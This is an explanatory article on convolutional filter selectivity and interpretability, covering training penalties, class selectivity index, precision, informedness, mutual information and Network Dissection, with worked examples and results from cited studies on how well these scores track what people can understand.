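# Selective convolutional filters and interpretability: training penalties, selectivity metrics and how they are validated

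## What "selective" and "interpretable" mean for a convolutional filter

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that recognises images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each containing filters that detect patterns in the output of the layer before, and ends with a probability for every category it has learned, such as cat, truck or ski resort. A large network has thousands of filters, and nobody designs them by hand, so people who want to know how a network reaches its answers often start by asking what a single filter detects.

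Many filters are hard to interpret because the images that activate them seem to have little in common. Some researchers have therefore added a penalty to training that pushes each filter to respond to fewer images, classes or places in an image. They report that the filters become more selective, and therefore easier to understand. A computer can measure selectivity, but showing that people understand the filters better requires separate evidence.

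### From a kernel to a feature map

A filter applies a kernel, a small grid of learned weights, often 3×3. For example, a kernel might have three rows that are each −1, 0, 1. The network places this kernel over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds the nine products. It then moves the kernel one pixel over and repeats the calculation.

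Suppose the image is six pixels by six, black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right. Over an all-black patch, the sum is 0. Over a patch that straddles the boundary, the right-hand column contributes 3 and the left-hand column nothing, so the sum is 3. Over an all-white patch, the two columns cancel and the sum is 0 again. Each row of the resulting 4×4 grid is 0, 3, 3, 0, so the kernel detects vertical edges. The grid is called the feature map, and each number in it is an activation.

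Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the white half is on the left, the same kernel yields 0, −3, −3, 0, and the ReLU turns all of these into zero, so the filter responds only to edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right. The network also adds a learned constant, the bias, before the ReLU, which sets how strong a pattern must be to produce any activation.

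A colour image has three channels, so a filter applied to it has three kernels, one per channel, and sums their outputs. In deeper layers, the input channels are the previous layer's feature maps, so a filter applied to 256 maps has 256 kernels. People can rarely tell from the weights what these deeper filters do, so they look at the activations instead.

"Filter" and "unit" here both mean one output channel of a layer, treated as a single detector. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any part of a network that gives one number per input and can have a meaning of its own. A filter gives a map of numbers, so researchers first have to reduce the map to one number. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) takes the map's mean, while *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and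 colleagues, 2020) uses its peak when it tests a unit as a classifier. The choice matters because a filter that responds intensely in one small area has a high peak but a low mean.

### Training, and what a penalty adds

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a single number, the loss. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. A penalty, or regulariser, is an extra term:

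total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for a lower penalty. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the loss, so a positive α promotes selectivity and a negative α discourages it. Such a term is computed only from activations and doesn't measure whether people can understand the filters. Training favors any change of weights that lowers the total loss.

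Most of the experiments use one of four image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its most common version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. Training on small images takes less computation, which makes it easier to train and compare many networks, but small images contain less detail for a person to recognise.

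### Selectivity and its history

Selectivity is how unevenly a unit responds across images, classes or concepts. Measured across classes, it ranges from zero, when the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to a maximum, when the unit responds to only one class. A filter that detects wheels responds to cars, trucks and buses, so it looks unselective by class even though one word describes what it detects. A polysemantic unit, which responds strongly to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets, can get the same middling score but has no such simple description. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes polysemantic units to a shortage of neurons, which makes the network pack several features into one neuron.

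Low selectivity is not in itself a defect. Neuroscientists have long studied a similar property in the brain, called mixed selectivity. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), theorists in that field consider it useful because it lets a population of cells represent more things more flexibly.

The practice of asking what one unit responds to also comes from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, showing that some responded to edges of one orientation. Later researchers found cells that responded most strongly to faces, and neuroscientists still argue over whether the brain has "grandmother cells", each devoted to a single object. Others studied whole populations of cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites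 recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which the details of a task could still be read from the remaining neurons after the experimenters left out every individually selective one.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to classify 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. They showed paid workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, cropped to the active region, and asked them to name a common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Many of the themes in the deeper layers were objects, though the training labels named only scenes. The phrase "object detector" caught on, as did the idea that a network might be made up of parts that can be named.

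### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A researcher who calls a unit interpretable may mean that it matches a concept with a name. Network Dissection is a method for measuring this match. Bau and colleagues compared the places where a unit's activation was in its top 1% with the places where a separate model had found, for example, an airplane. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Unit 150 in a scene classifier matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%, above the 4% minimum the researchers set for counting a match. Despite the low overlap, a simple threshold on the same unit separated airplanes from the other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

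"Interpretable" can also mean that people can predict when the unit will fire. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe such a test for whole models, in which a person sees an explanation and a new input and has to predict the model's output. For single units, Oikarinen and colleagues ask that an explanation describe both which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not.

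Judging whether a label fits a unit also requires looking at the inputs that do not activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets and is shown six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates for the dogs and the cat, and both "pet" and "animal" describe those three pictures. But if "animal" were the right label, the unit would also activate for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. IoU penalizes this error, giving "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. The 60-image test of Zhou and colleagues cannot detect it, because the workers never saw the images that did not activate a unit.

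Finally, "interpretable" may mean that the unit affects the network's output in the way its label suggests. The usual test is ablation, which involves silencing the unit in a trained network and seeing what changes. Bau and colleagues found that the four units that mattered most for the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they silenced those four of the layer's 512 units, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Silencing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, but barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene classes.

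Not every well-labelled unit has such a role. One text network has a "sentiment neuron" that tracks whether a review is favourable. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment in which removing this neuron hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Other units may have carried the same information, so a null result from ablation is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that a positive result shows that the output depends on a unit, but not what the unit contributes.

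### Four claims behind one sentence

"This penalty makes filters more interpretable" is short for several claims, and each calls for its own test.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The penalty changes the score | Train matching networks with and without it, and compare their scores |
| The score tracks a concept | Check whether high-scoring units respond to most images of one nameable thing and to little else |
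| People understand the unit better | Ask people to predict how the unit will respond to new images |
| The unit matters to the output | Silence it and see which answers change |

A penalty that acts directly on a score will usually change that score, so a rise in it is the least surprising of these results. Evidence for one claim also does not establish the next. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from unit 1199 in the fc6 layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. That layer is fully connected, so the unit is not a filter, but researchers score both in the same way.

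Of the 60 images that activate this unit most, 59 show monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity index (the difference between its mean activation for its top class and its mean activation for all other images, divided by the sum of the two means) is 0.92 out of 1. It is a butterfly detector by the three-quarters rule of Zhou and colleagues. But Gale and colleagues looked at all 1,241 monarch images that the network classified correctly. The 59 in the top group are about 5% of these, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the unit at all.

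The high index is correct, because the unit's response averages 39 for monarch butterflies and less than 2 for all other images, most of which give exactly zero. But the index doesn't measure how many monarchs the unit misses, and the unit fails as a monarch detector despite its high selectivity. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown feature that is merely more common in pictures of monarchs.

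### When a score can stand in for understanding

A selectivity score is an easily computed proxy for human understanding, which is slow and expensive to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept experiments that use a proxy instead of people, but consider them most appropriate after someone has validated the proxy, for instance in tests with people.

Medical researchers have worked out how to validate a proxy, because many trials measure blood pressure or tumour size instead of the outcomes patients care about. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence that the proxy correlates with the outcome across patients, and that the treatment's effect on the proxy correlates with its effect on the outcome across trials. Blood pressure meets the second, stricter requirement, based on an analysis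 of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. Many proxies do not. In one review of cancer trials, 52% of the proxies had only a low trial-level correlation with survival.

For filters, the equivalent of patient-level evidence is that people predict high-scoring units better than low-scoring ones within a network. If penalties that raise the score more also raise people's accuracy more, that is equivalent to trial-level evidence. Ordinary networks can't provide this trial-level evidence because nobody has intervened on their scores.

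Even good validation in one setting may not apply in another. Manyara and colleagues warn that evidence from blood-pressure drugs may not hold for renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidney. Interpretability seems to have a similar problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues found signs that people favour different proxies on different datasets.

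A further problem arises when the proxy becomes the target of training. This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and ask what happens to G among cases with ever higher M.

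Whether raising the score M also raises the goal G depends on how often the discrepancy ξ takes extreme values. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and G has twice the variance of ξ, then at high scores about two thirds of each further gain in M is a gain in G. The correlation between M and G weakens as M rises, but G still improves, which is why the paper calls this case benign. If ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that huge discrepancies are not very rare, a huge M usually comes from a large ξ. In the paper's example, where large discrepancies also go with small values of G, G falls towards its minimum. Nobody knows which case describes selectivity scores.

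The model also covers only the selection of high scorers from a fixed population, whereas a penalty creates units that ordinary training might never produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this danger extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leaves the range where the correlation held. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also lists a causal form, in which the proxy correlates with the goal without causing it, so changing one need not change the other.

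Lowering a filter's bias can raise its class selectivity index without changing its kernel. Suppose a filter averages 4 on its top class and 2 on all other images, which gives an index of 0.33. If every activation is at least 1.5, lowering the bias by 1.5 reduces the averages to 2.5 and 0.5 and raises the index to 0.67. The filter still ranks all images in the same order. In an ordinary network, a high index may well be a sign that a filter has learned something specific, but training can also raise the index by lowering the bias. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test people on units from networks trained with the penalty and units from matching networks trained without it.

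## Class-based selectivity scores and how far they agree

Lowering a filter's bias is only one way to raise its class selectivity index without making it a better detector. The index compares average responses, and very different response patterns can have the same average. Other researchers score a unit by the classes of the images that activate it most, or treat it as a classifier and count its mistakes. Researchers use all of these scores to measure selectivity, and all of them rely on the dataset's class labels, but the scores often give conflicting results for the same unit.

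### Four scores and what they leave out

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from similar measures in neuroscience. They averaged each feature map into one number, then averaged that number over the test images of each class. If μ_top is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average across all other classes, then

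index = (μ_top − μ_rest) / (μ_top + μ_rest)

Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the index runs from 0 to 1. An index of s means that the unit's average activation for its top class is (1 + s) / (1 − s) times its average for the rest, which is 3 times at s = 0.5 and 19 times at s = 0.9. Two units with the same averages get the same index, even if one responds moderately to every image of its class and the other responds strongly to only a few.

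Precision is the share of a unit's top images that come from one class:

precision = top images from the class / all top images

Gale and colleagues calculated a unit's precision as the share of its 60 most activating images that belonged to the most common class among them. Zhou and colleagues, who devised the measure, had let workers name any theme they saw, such as "blue" or "vertical lines", so a unit that detects blue things could score high on their version and low on Gale and colleagues' version. Both versions use only the top 60 images, so neither measures how much of the class or theme the unit misses.

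For the remaining two scores, a researcher picks a threshold and counts every image above it as a detection.

recall = class images above the threshold / all class images

specificity = other images below the threshold / all other images

Recall at 95% precision is the highest recall a unit can reach while at least 95% of the images above the activation threshold belong to the class. A stricter version allows no images from other classes, so the score can fall to zero if a single image from another class activates the unit most. Both versions treat all errors alike, so a school-bus unit that also responds to minibuses can score as badly as one that also responds to teapots.

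Informedness combines the two kinds of error:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is the share of a class's images that activate a unit above a threshold, minus the share of other images that do. It is 0 when the threshold does not separate the class from the rest, and 1 for a perfect detector. Gale and colleagues searched every class and threshold for the highest value. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity on another scale, so the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues reported for their airplane unit corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

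Informedness does not depend on how rare the class is. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 1% of the images outside a class is about ten times the number of images in it.

### The same unit under different scores

Suppose a collection has 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. A unit's activation is 1.0 on every image of class A, 10 on 0.3% of all other images, scattered over many classes, and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 1.0 for class A and 0.03 for the other images, so its index is 0.97 / 1.03, or about 0.94. But about 3,000 images from other classes activate the unit more strongly than any image of class A, so none of its top 100 images is from class A.

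Recall at 95% precision is also 0 for this "burst unit". Its informedness, however, is almost perfect at 0.997, because a threshold of 0.5 catches every image of class A and only 0.3% of the others. Yet only a quarter of the images above that threshold are from class A.

Suppose that another unit gives 1.0 to every image of a furry animal and 0 to everything else, and that 200 of the 1,000 classes are furry animals. This unit is easy to describe, but it scores poorly on both measures. Its average for all classes other than its top one is 199/999, or about 0.20, so its index is only 0.67. Its top images are spread across 200 classes, so its precision is close to 0.

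A "sixty-image unit" fails in another way, because it outputs 1.0 for 60 images of class A and 0 for all other images, including the remaining 940 of class A.

| Unit | Index | Precision (top 60) | Recall at 95% precision | Highest informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst unit | 0.94 | near 0 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Fur unit | 0.67 | near 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Sixty-image unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

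The fur unit is the easiest of the three to understand, but the index ranks it last. Recall at 95% precision ranks the sixty-image unit first, even though that unit misses 94% of the images in its class.

A unit that rarely fires also tends to get a high index by chance. Suppose a unit outputs 1.0 for 1,000 images picked at random from the million, and 0 for the rest. Each class contains one of these images on average, but the class with the most usually contains five or six, which gives an index of about 0.7. If the unit fires on 10,000 random images, the index is about 0.36. A training penalty that makes units fire less often could therefore raise the index even if the units learned nothing about classes.

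### Gale and colleagues' measurements

These problems also occur in real networks. Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 233 of the 256 filters in conv5, the last convolutional layer. They also recorded 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow, which have 4,096 units each. Leaving out the misclassified images probably made the units look more selective than they are, because those images were the hardest to classify.

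In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 sampled units (about two thirds) had an index above 0.9, but only 14 (less than 1%) had a precision above 0.9. The two scores therefore give very different estimates of how much of the layer is highly selective.

Units that do well on both scores can still miss most of their class. Unit 255 in fc7 has an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. Its recall at perfect precision is 0.08, so at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch pictures did. No other unit in the sample had higher recall at perfect precision. Gale and colleagues also found no unit that responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any image of another. Earlier studies had found such units in small recurrent networks that had to hold several words in memory at once.

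The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this unit's best threshold were not monarchs, and that the figure was at least 96% for every unit. They call it the false-alarm rate. That term usually means the share of non-monarchs that pass the threshold, which cannot exceed 9% when informedness is 0.91. What they report is the share of the images above the threshold that are not monarchs. (With an informedness of 0.91 and only 1,241 monarchs, this share could not in fact be higher than about 98%, but the difference hardly affects the argument.)

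The figure looks bad in large part because monarchs are rare. There were 1,241 correctly classified monarch pictures and about 720,000 others. Even if a unit caught every monarch and only 1% of the other images, 85% of the images above its threshold would be false alarms. The choice of threshold adds to the problem because informedness gives one percentage point of recall (12 pictures here) the same weight as one percentage point of specificity (about 7,200 pictures). The highest informedness can therefore occur at a low threshold that lets in thousands of unrelated pictures.

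A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but greatly lowers recall. For example, the top 60 images for the butterfly unit in fc6 included only 5% of the monarchs. This low recall at high precision is therefore better evidence than the 99% figure against calling such units "object detectors".

Most of these examples come from fully connected layers, but Gale and colleagues also examined three filters in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Network Dissection had identified these filters as the best "bus" detectors in their networks.

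| Network and training images | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

On average, all three filters respond more to images of buses than to other images. But none reaches the precision of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required of an object detector, and the first filter's top images include no buses.

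### Asking people to name what a unit detects

A unit that scores low on the dataset's classes could still detect something else that people would recognise, so Gale and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. They used activation maximisation to create images that excite a chosen unit. A generator network produces an image, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's input over 200 steps to raise the unit's activation while keeping the image realistic. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel.

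The experiment covered 3,299 panels: all 256 filters in conv5, half of the units in fc6, and 995 of the 1,000 units in the output layer, fc8, where each unit is trained to represent one class. Five or six paid volunteers viewed each panel, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so. When at least 80% said yes for a unit, Gale and colleagues compared the names with each other, with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most, and with the class that had the highest average activation.

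| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name fits the most activating photograph | Name fits the top class by the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

Output units have known classes, so they show how well the test works. People usually named the right class, but about 40% of the output units did not reach the 80% mark, so the test misses many units with a clear function. The hidden layers did far worse, with only about 11 of the 256 filters in conv5 reaching the mark.

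Even on those 11 filters, whose meaning looked clearest to people, the names people gave never matched the top class by the index. People mostly agreed with each other. For example, everyone who saw the panel for filter 183 thought it showed an object, and the most common answer was dogs. The photograph that activated the filter most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Eleven filters are too few to estimate precisely how often people and the index disagree.

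The experiment's instructions ruled out many units that people can understand, so its results do not show how many units are understandable. In training, the volunteers learned to answer "no" when the images in a panel shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so a unit that detected fur perfectly would probably have failed. The generated images may also have been harder to interpret than photographs, but the experiment did not test this.

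### Can a unit be a detector of something smaller than a class?

An obvious objection to Gale and colleagues is that they looked for detectors of whole objects, which a convolutional network has little need for in its middle layers. To recognize a monarch butterfly, the network could detect wings, orange patches and black veins separately and combine them at the end.

Bau and colleagues matched filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they matched filters to 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so most of the matched concepts there were not whole objects. A filter for wood or for red can be easy to understand and still score badly against every class.

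Whether a unit counts as selective also depends on how broad the concept is. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and several if the concepts are species. ImageNet divides animals into very narrow classes, including many dog breeds, so class-based scores especially penalize units that detect features the breeds share.

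Gale and colleagues partly accept this. They attribute the butterfly unit in fc6 to an unknown feature, and they admit that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. Their results therefore do not show that hidden units are uninterpretable, and a low class score alone is not evidence that a unit is uninterpretable.

Their criticism of the scores is more convincing. Even if the burst unit detects a texture, its index of 0.94 would be misleading, because it suggests a strong link to one class when the unit's top images came from many. The evidence from the bus filters is also hard to dismiss. The label "bus" came from Network Dissection and covers three ImageNet classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so it was not too narrow. Those filters may well detect something sensible, such as rows of windows, but then "bus" is the wrong label.

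Researchers also have to count misses when they claim that a unit detects a part rather than a class. To show that a unit detects fur, they have to check how many pictures of fur activate it and how many of the pictures that activate it show no fur. Gale and colleagues checked this only for classes, so their results don't show how many of AlexNet's units would pass for a part or a texture.

### Later checks on the scores themselves

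More recently, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of the scores directly in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they took a unit and its correct concept and randomly deleted half of the concept's labels. In the extra-labels test, they added about as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A good score should fall in both tests, and they counted the share of units for which each score fell.

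Precision among top images never fell when they added wrong labels, because the top images still had the concept. They call this measure "recall" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, which swaps the names of precision and recall. When they deleted half the labels, informedness, which they rescale and call inverse balanced accuracy, fell for 64% of units. The difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the concept, which is the numerator of the index, fell for only 60%.

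They trace most failures to rare concepts. If a class is one of 1,000, deleting half of its labels barely changes the average over everything else. They did not test the index itself, but a short calculation shows it has the same weakness. A perfect detector for one class in 1,000 has an index of 1, which falls only to 0.999 after the deletion.

The index is therefore poor at revealing a polysemantic unit. For a unit that responds equally to every image of m classes out of C, and to nothing else, the formula simplifies to

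index = (C − m) / (C + m − 2)

An index near 1 does not show that a unit has a single meaning. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to teapots and monarch butterflies scores 0.998, and one that responds to ten unrelated classes scores 0.98.

Five scores passed both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues then used units whose function they already knew, mostly from output layers, to measure how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88; IoU, F1 and informedness reached 0.81; the difference in means reached 0.70; and precision among top images reached 0.67. Informedness did nearly as well as IoU despite failing one of the checks, so a score that fails a check can still be useful.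 Output units are the easy case, and the ranking may differ for hidden filters.

Selectivity scores also disagree beyond rare classes and old networks. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four scores for a single broad category, faces, in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Under the first, a face selectivity index, a unit is selective if it responds at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. The second, d-prime, measures the gap between the responses to faces and to other things relative to their spread. The other two are statistical tests of whether the responses to faces are higher.

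When each position in a feature map was scored separately, the face selectivity index marked up to 20% of units as selective, and the other three scores marked at most 3%. When whole filters were scored, d-prime marked the most, up to 35%. Reducing each feature map to its mean consistently gave fewer selective filters than reducing it to its peak.

They also ranked filters by how much silencing them harmed face recognition. The face selectivity index came closest to this ranking, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29. When they chose 96 filters by each score and trained a simple classifier on the activations, it identified faces about equally well for every score. The sets contain different filters but about the same amount of information about faces. A researcher who needs a group of face-related filters can probably use any of these scores, but claiming that a particular filter is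 selective requires justifying the choice of score.

### Measuring selectivity as information

Some researchers use information theory instead of averages and thresholds. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Morcos and colleagues used it alongside the index because the index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class.

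The index and mutual information can move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each filter's activations to a standard mean and spread. Batch normalisation substantially lowered the filters' index but raised their mutual information with the class. A researcher who measured only the index would conclude that the filters had become less informative about classes.

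The fur unit shows why this happens. It splits the images into one fifth and four fifths, which gives 0.72 bits of information about the class. A perfect detector for one class in 1,000 gives only 0.011 bits, because it is nearly always inactive, and inactivity rules out only one class. Mutual information is therefore higher for units that divide the classes more evenly, whether or not the division makes sense to a person.

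*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) defines a measure that favours narrow units instead. Its "KL selectivity" asks how far a unit's distribution of responses to one class differs from its distribution over all images, and takes the class with the largest difference:

KL selectivity = max over classes y of Σ P(t | y) log [P(t | y) / P(t)]

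Here t is the unit's response. The single-class detector scores about 10 bits and the fur unit scores 2.3. The paper proves that no group of classes can score higher than the best single class. The measure is therefore quick to compute, but it cannot reveal when a unit's real concept is a group of classes, such as everything with fur.

One way around this is to keep a unit's score for every class. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) does this for spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent, by computing the mutual information between a unit's firing and each class separately. A fur unit would have similar values for all the furry classes. Another way is to group related concepts first. *TopK Language Models* (2025) takes the words that strongly activate a neuron in a language model and uses entropy to measure how widely they spread across clusters of meaning, so a neuron that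 responds to many related words can count as selective. An image version would need a sensible way of grouping classes, and if the groups were vehicles, tools and animals, there would still be no group for fur.

Every one of these definitions depends on which concepts are in the list. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, make the dependence explicit. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using hospital records with diagnosis codes as the concepts. For each neuron and diagnosis, they found the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information about that diagnosis, and took minus its logarithm as the "surprisal". They then defined

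selectivity = surprisal for one concept / sum of surprisals for all concepts

Adding concepts to the list increases the sum, so a shorter list tends to give higher selectivity values. The average expected by chance is 1 divided by the number of concepts. The highest selectivity they found was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations, which they considered too low for a cell that responds to only one concept. On another task, the most selective neuron reached 0.53, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of neurons and concepts searched.

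A follow-up by Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), *ConceptTracer*, shows that the list can have a large effect. They replaced surprisal with mutual information, scaled from 0 to 1, and sorted the diagnoses into 24 broad, 282 medium and 354 narrow concepts. The significant results fell into two clusters, with high selectivity for the broad concepts and low selectivity for the medium and narrow ones. The paper attributes this split to the formula.

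For example, suppose a neuron scores 0.4 on one concept and 0.02 on every other. With 24 concepts, its selectivity is 0.4 / 0.86, or 0.47. With 354 concepts, the same neuron's selectivity is 0.4 / 7.46, or 0.05.

The class selectivity index also depends on the list of classes, but in the opposite direction, because it uses the average over the other classes rather than their sum. Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 have fur (cat, deer, dog and horse), so a perfect fur detector scores 0.50. Adding 90 classes without fur would raise its index to 0.94. An index from a CIFAR-10 network is therefore not directly comparable to one from an ImageNet network.

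Knauer and colleagues also tested their scores against chance by shuffling the labels across samples and recomputing the scores. They found that under 1% of the neurons were significantly linked to a specific concept. The same test would suit the class index, especially now that Leavitt and Morcos have used that index as a training target. It would show how much of a rise in the index comes merely from units firing less often.

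## Training each filter to match one object part, class or concept

Class labels do not cover fur, wheels or heads, so a class-based score cannot show that a filter detects one of them. Network Dissection compares filters with a much longer list of concepts. Since its publication in 2017, researchers have trained filters to match a single object part, class or concept, and they report better scores in each case. But a better score is weak evidence if it measures the same property that the training penalty was designed to increase.

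### How Network Dissection labels a filter

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several labelled image collections into Broden, a dataset labelled with 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, so one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

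Network Dissection labels a filter by running every Broden image through the network and finding the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. It enlarges each feature map to the size of its image and marks the region above that level. It then calculates the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked regions and each concept, adding up pixels over all images that have labels in the concept's category. If a filter's highest IoU exceeds 0.04, the filter counts as a detector for that concept. A layer's score is its number of "unique detectors", meaning the number of different concepts its filters detect, so ten filters that detect dogs add only one to the score.

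The 0.5% level limits the IoU because a filter can mark no more than about 0.5% of the pixels. Every Broden pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9.1% of the pixels. Even a filter that fires only on that colour has an IoU of at most about 0.5 / 9.1, or 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no filter can exceed an IoU of 0.04 for it. An IoU of 0.05 can therefore be close to the maximum for one concept and poor for another.

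Bau and colleagues report that using a different IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for estimating how many filters people could understand.

The fixed list of concepts is a more serious limit. If a filter detects something that Broden has no label for, it gets no label or a wrong one, however obvious its pattern is to a person. Each filter also keeps only its best label, which can hide a second meaning. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, shows a filter that responds to both horses and dogs. Network Dissection also uses the same images to pick the best of 1,197 labels and to score it, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate images for the two steps.

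Bau and colleagues asked paid workers to check the labels. For each filter, the workers saw 15 images with the filter's most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test covered only filters for which people had already agreed on a description, including 194 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's conv5. In conv5, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written descriptions.

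*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) cites the 71% as the share of AlexNet's filters that are interpretable. But the 71% is a share of 194 filters, which makes about 138, or 54% of the layer. It also averages over large differences between kinds of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that in conv5 the workers accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. The low rate for textures is a reason for caution about counts of texture detectors, including those for the Hebbian penalty, which borrows a learning rule from neuroscience and is covered in the next section.

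### Rotation, dropout and batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of filters do. Suppose one filter has activation d on dogs and another has activation c on cars. A rotation can replace them with two new units, (d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2. The next layer can recover d and c by adding and subtracting the new units, so no information is lost, but the first new unit fires for both dogs and cars.

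Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 filters in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. When they then retrained the layers above conv5, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

This is good evidence that ordinary training tends to align concepts with single filters. It also shows that accuracy is not a measure of interpretability, since two equally accurate networks can differ greatly in their number of detectors. One rotated unit looked like a consistent head detector in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's.

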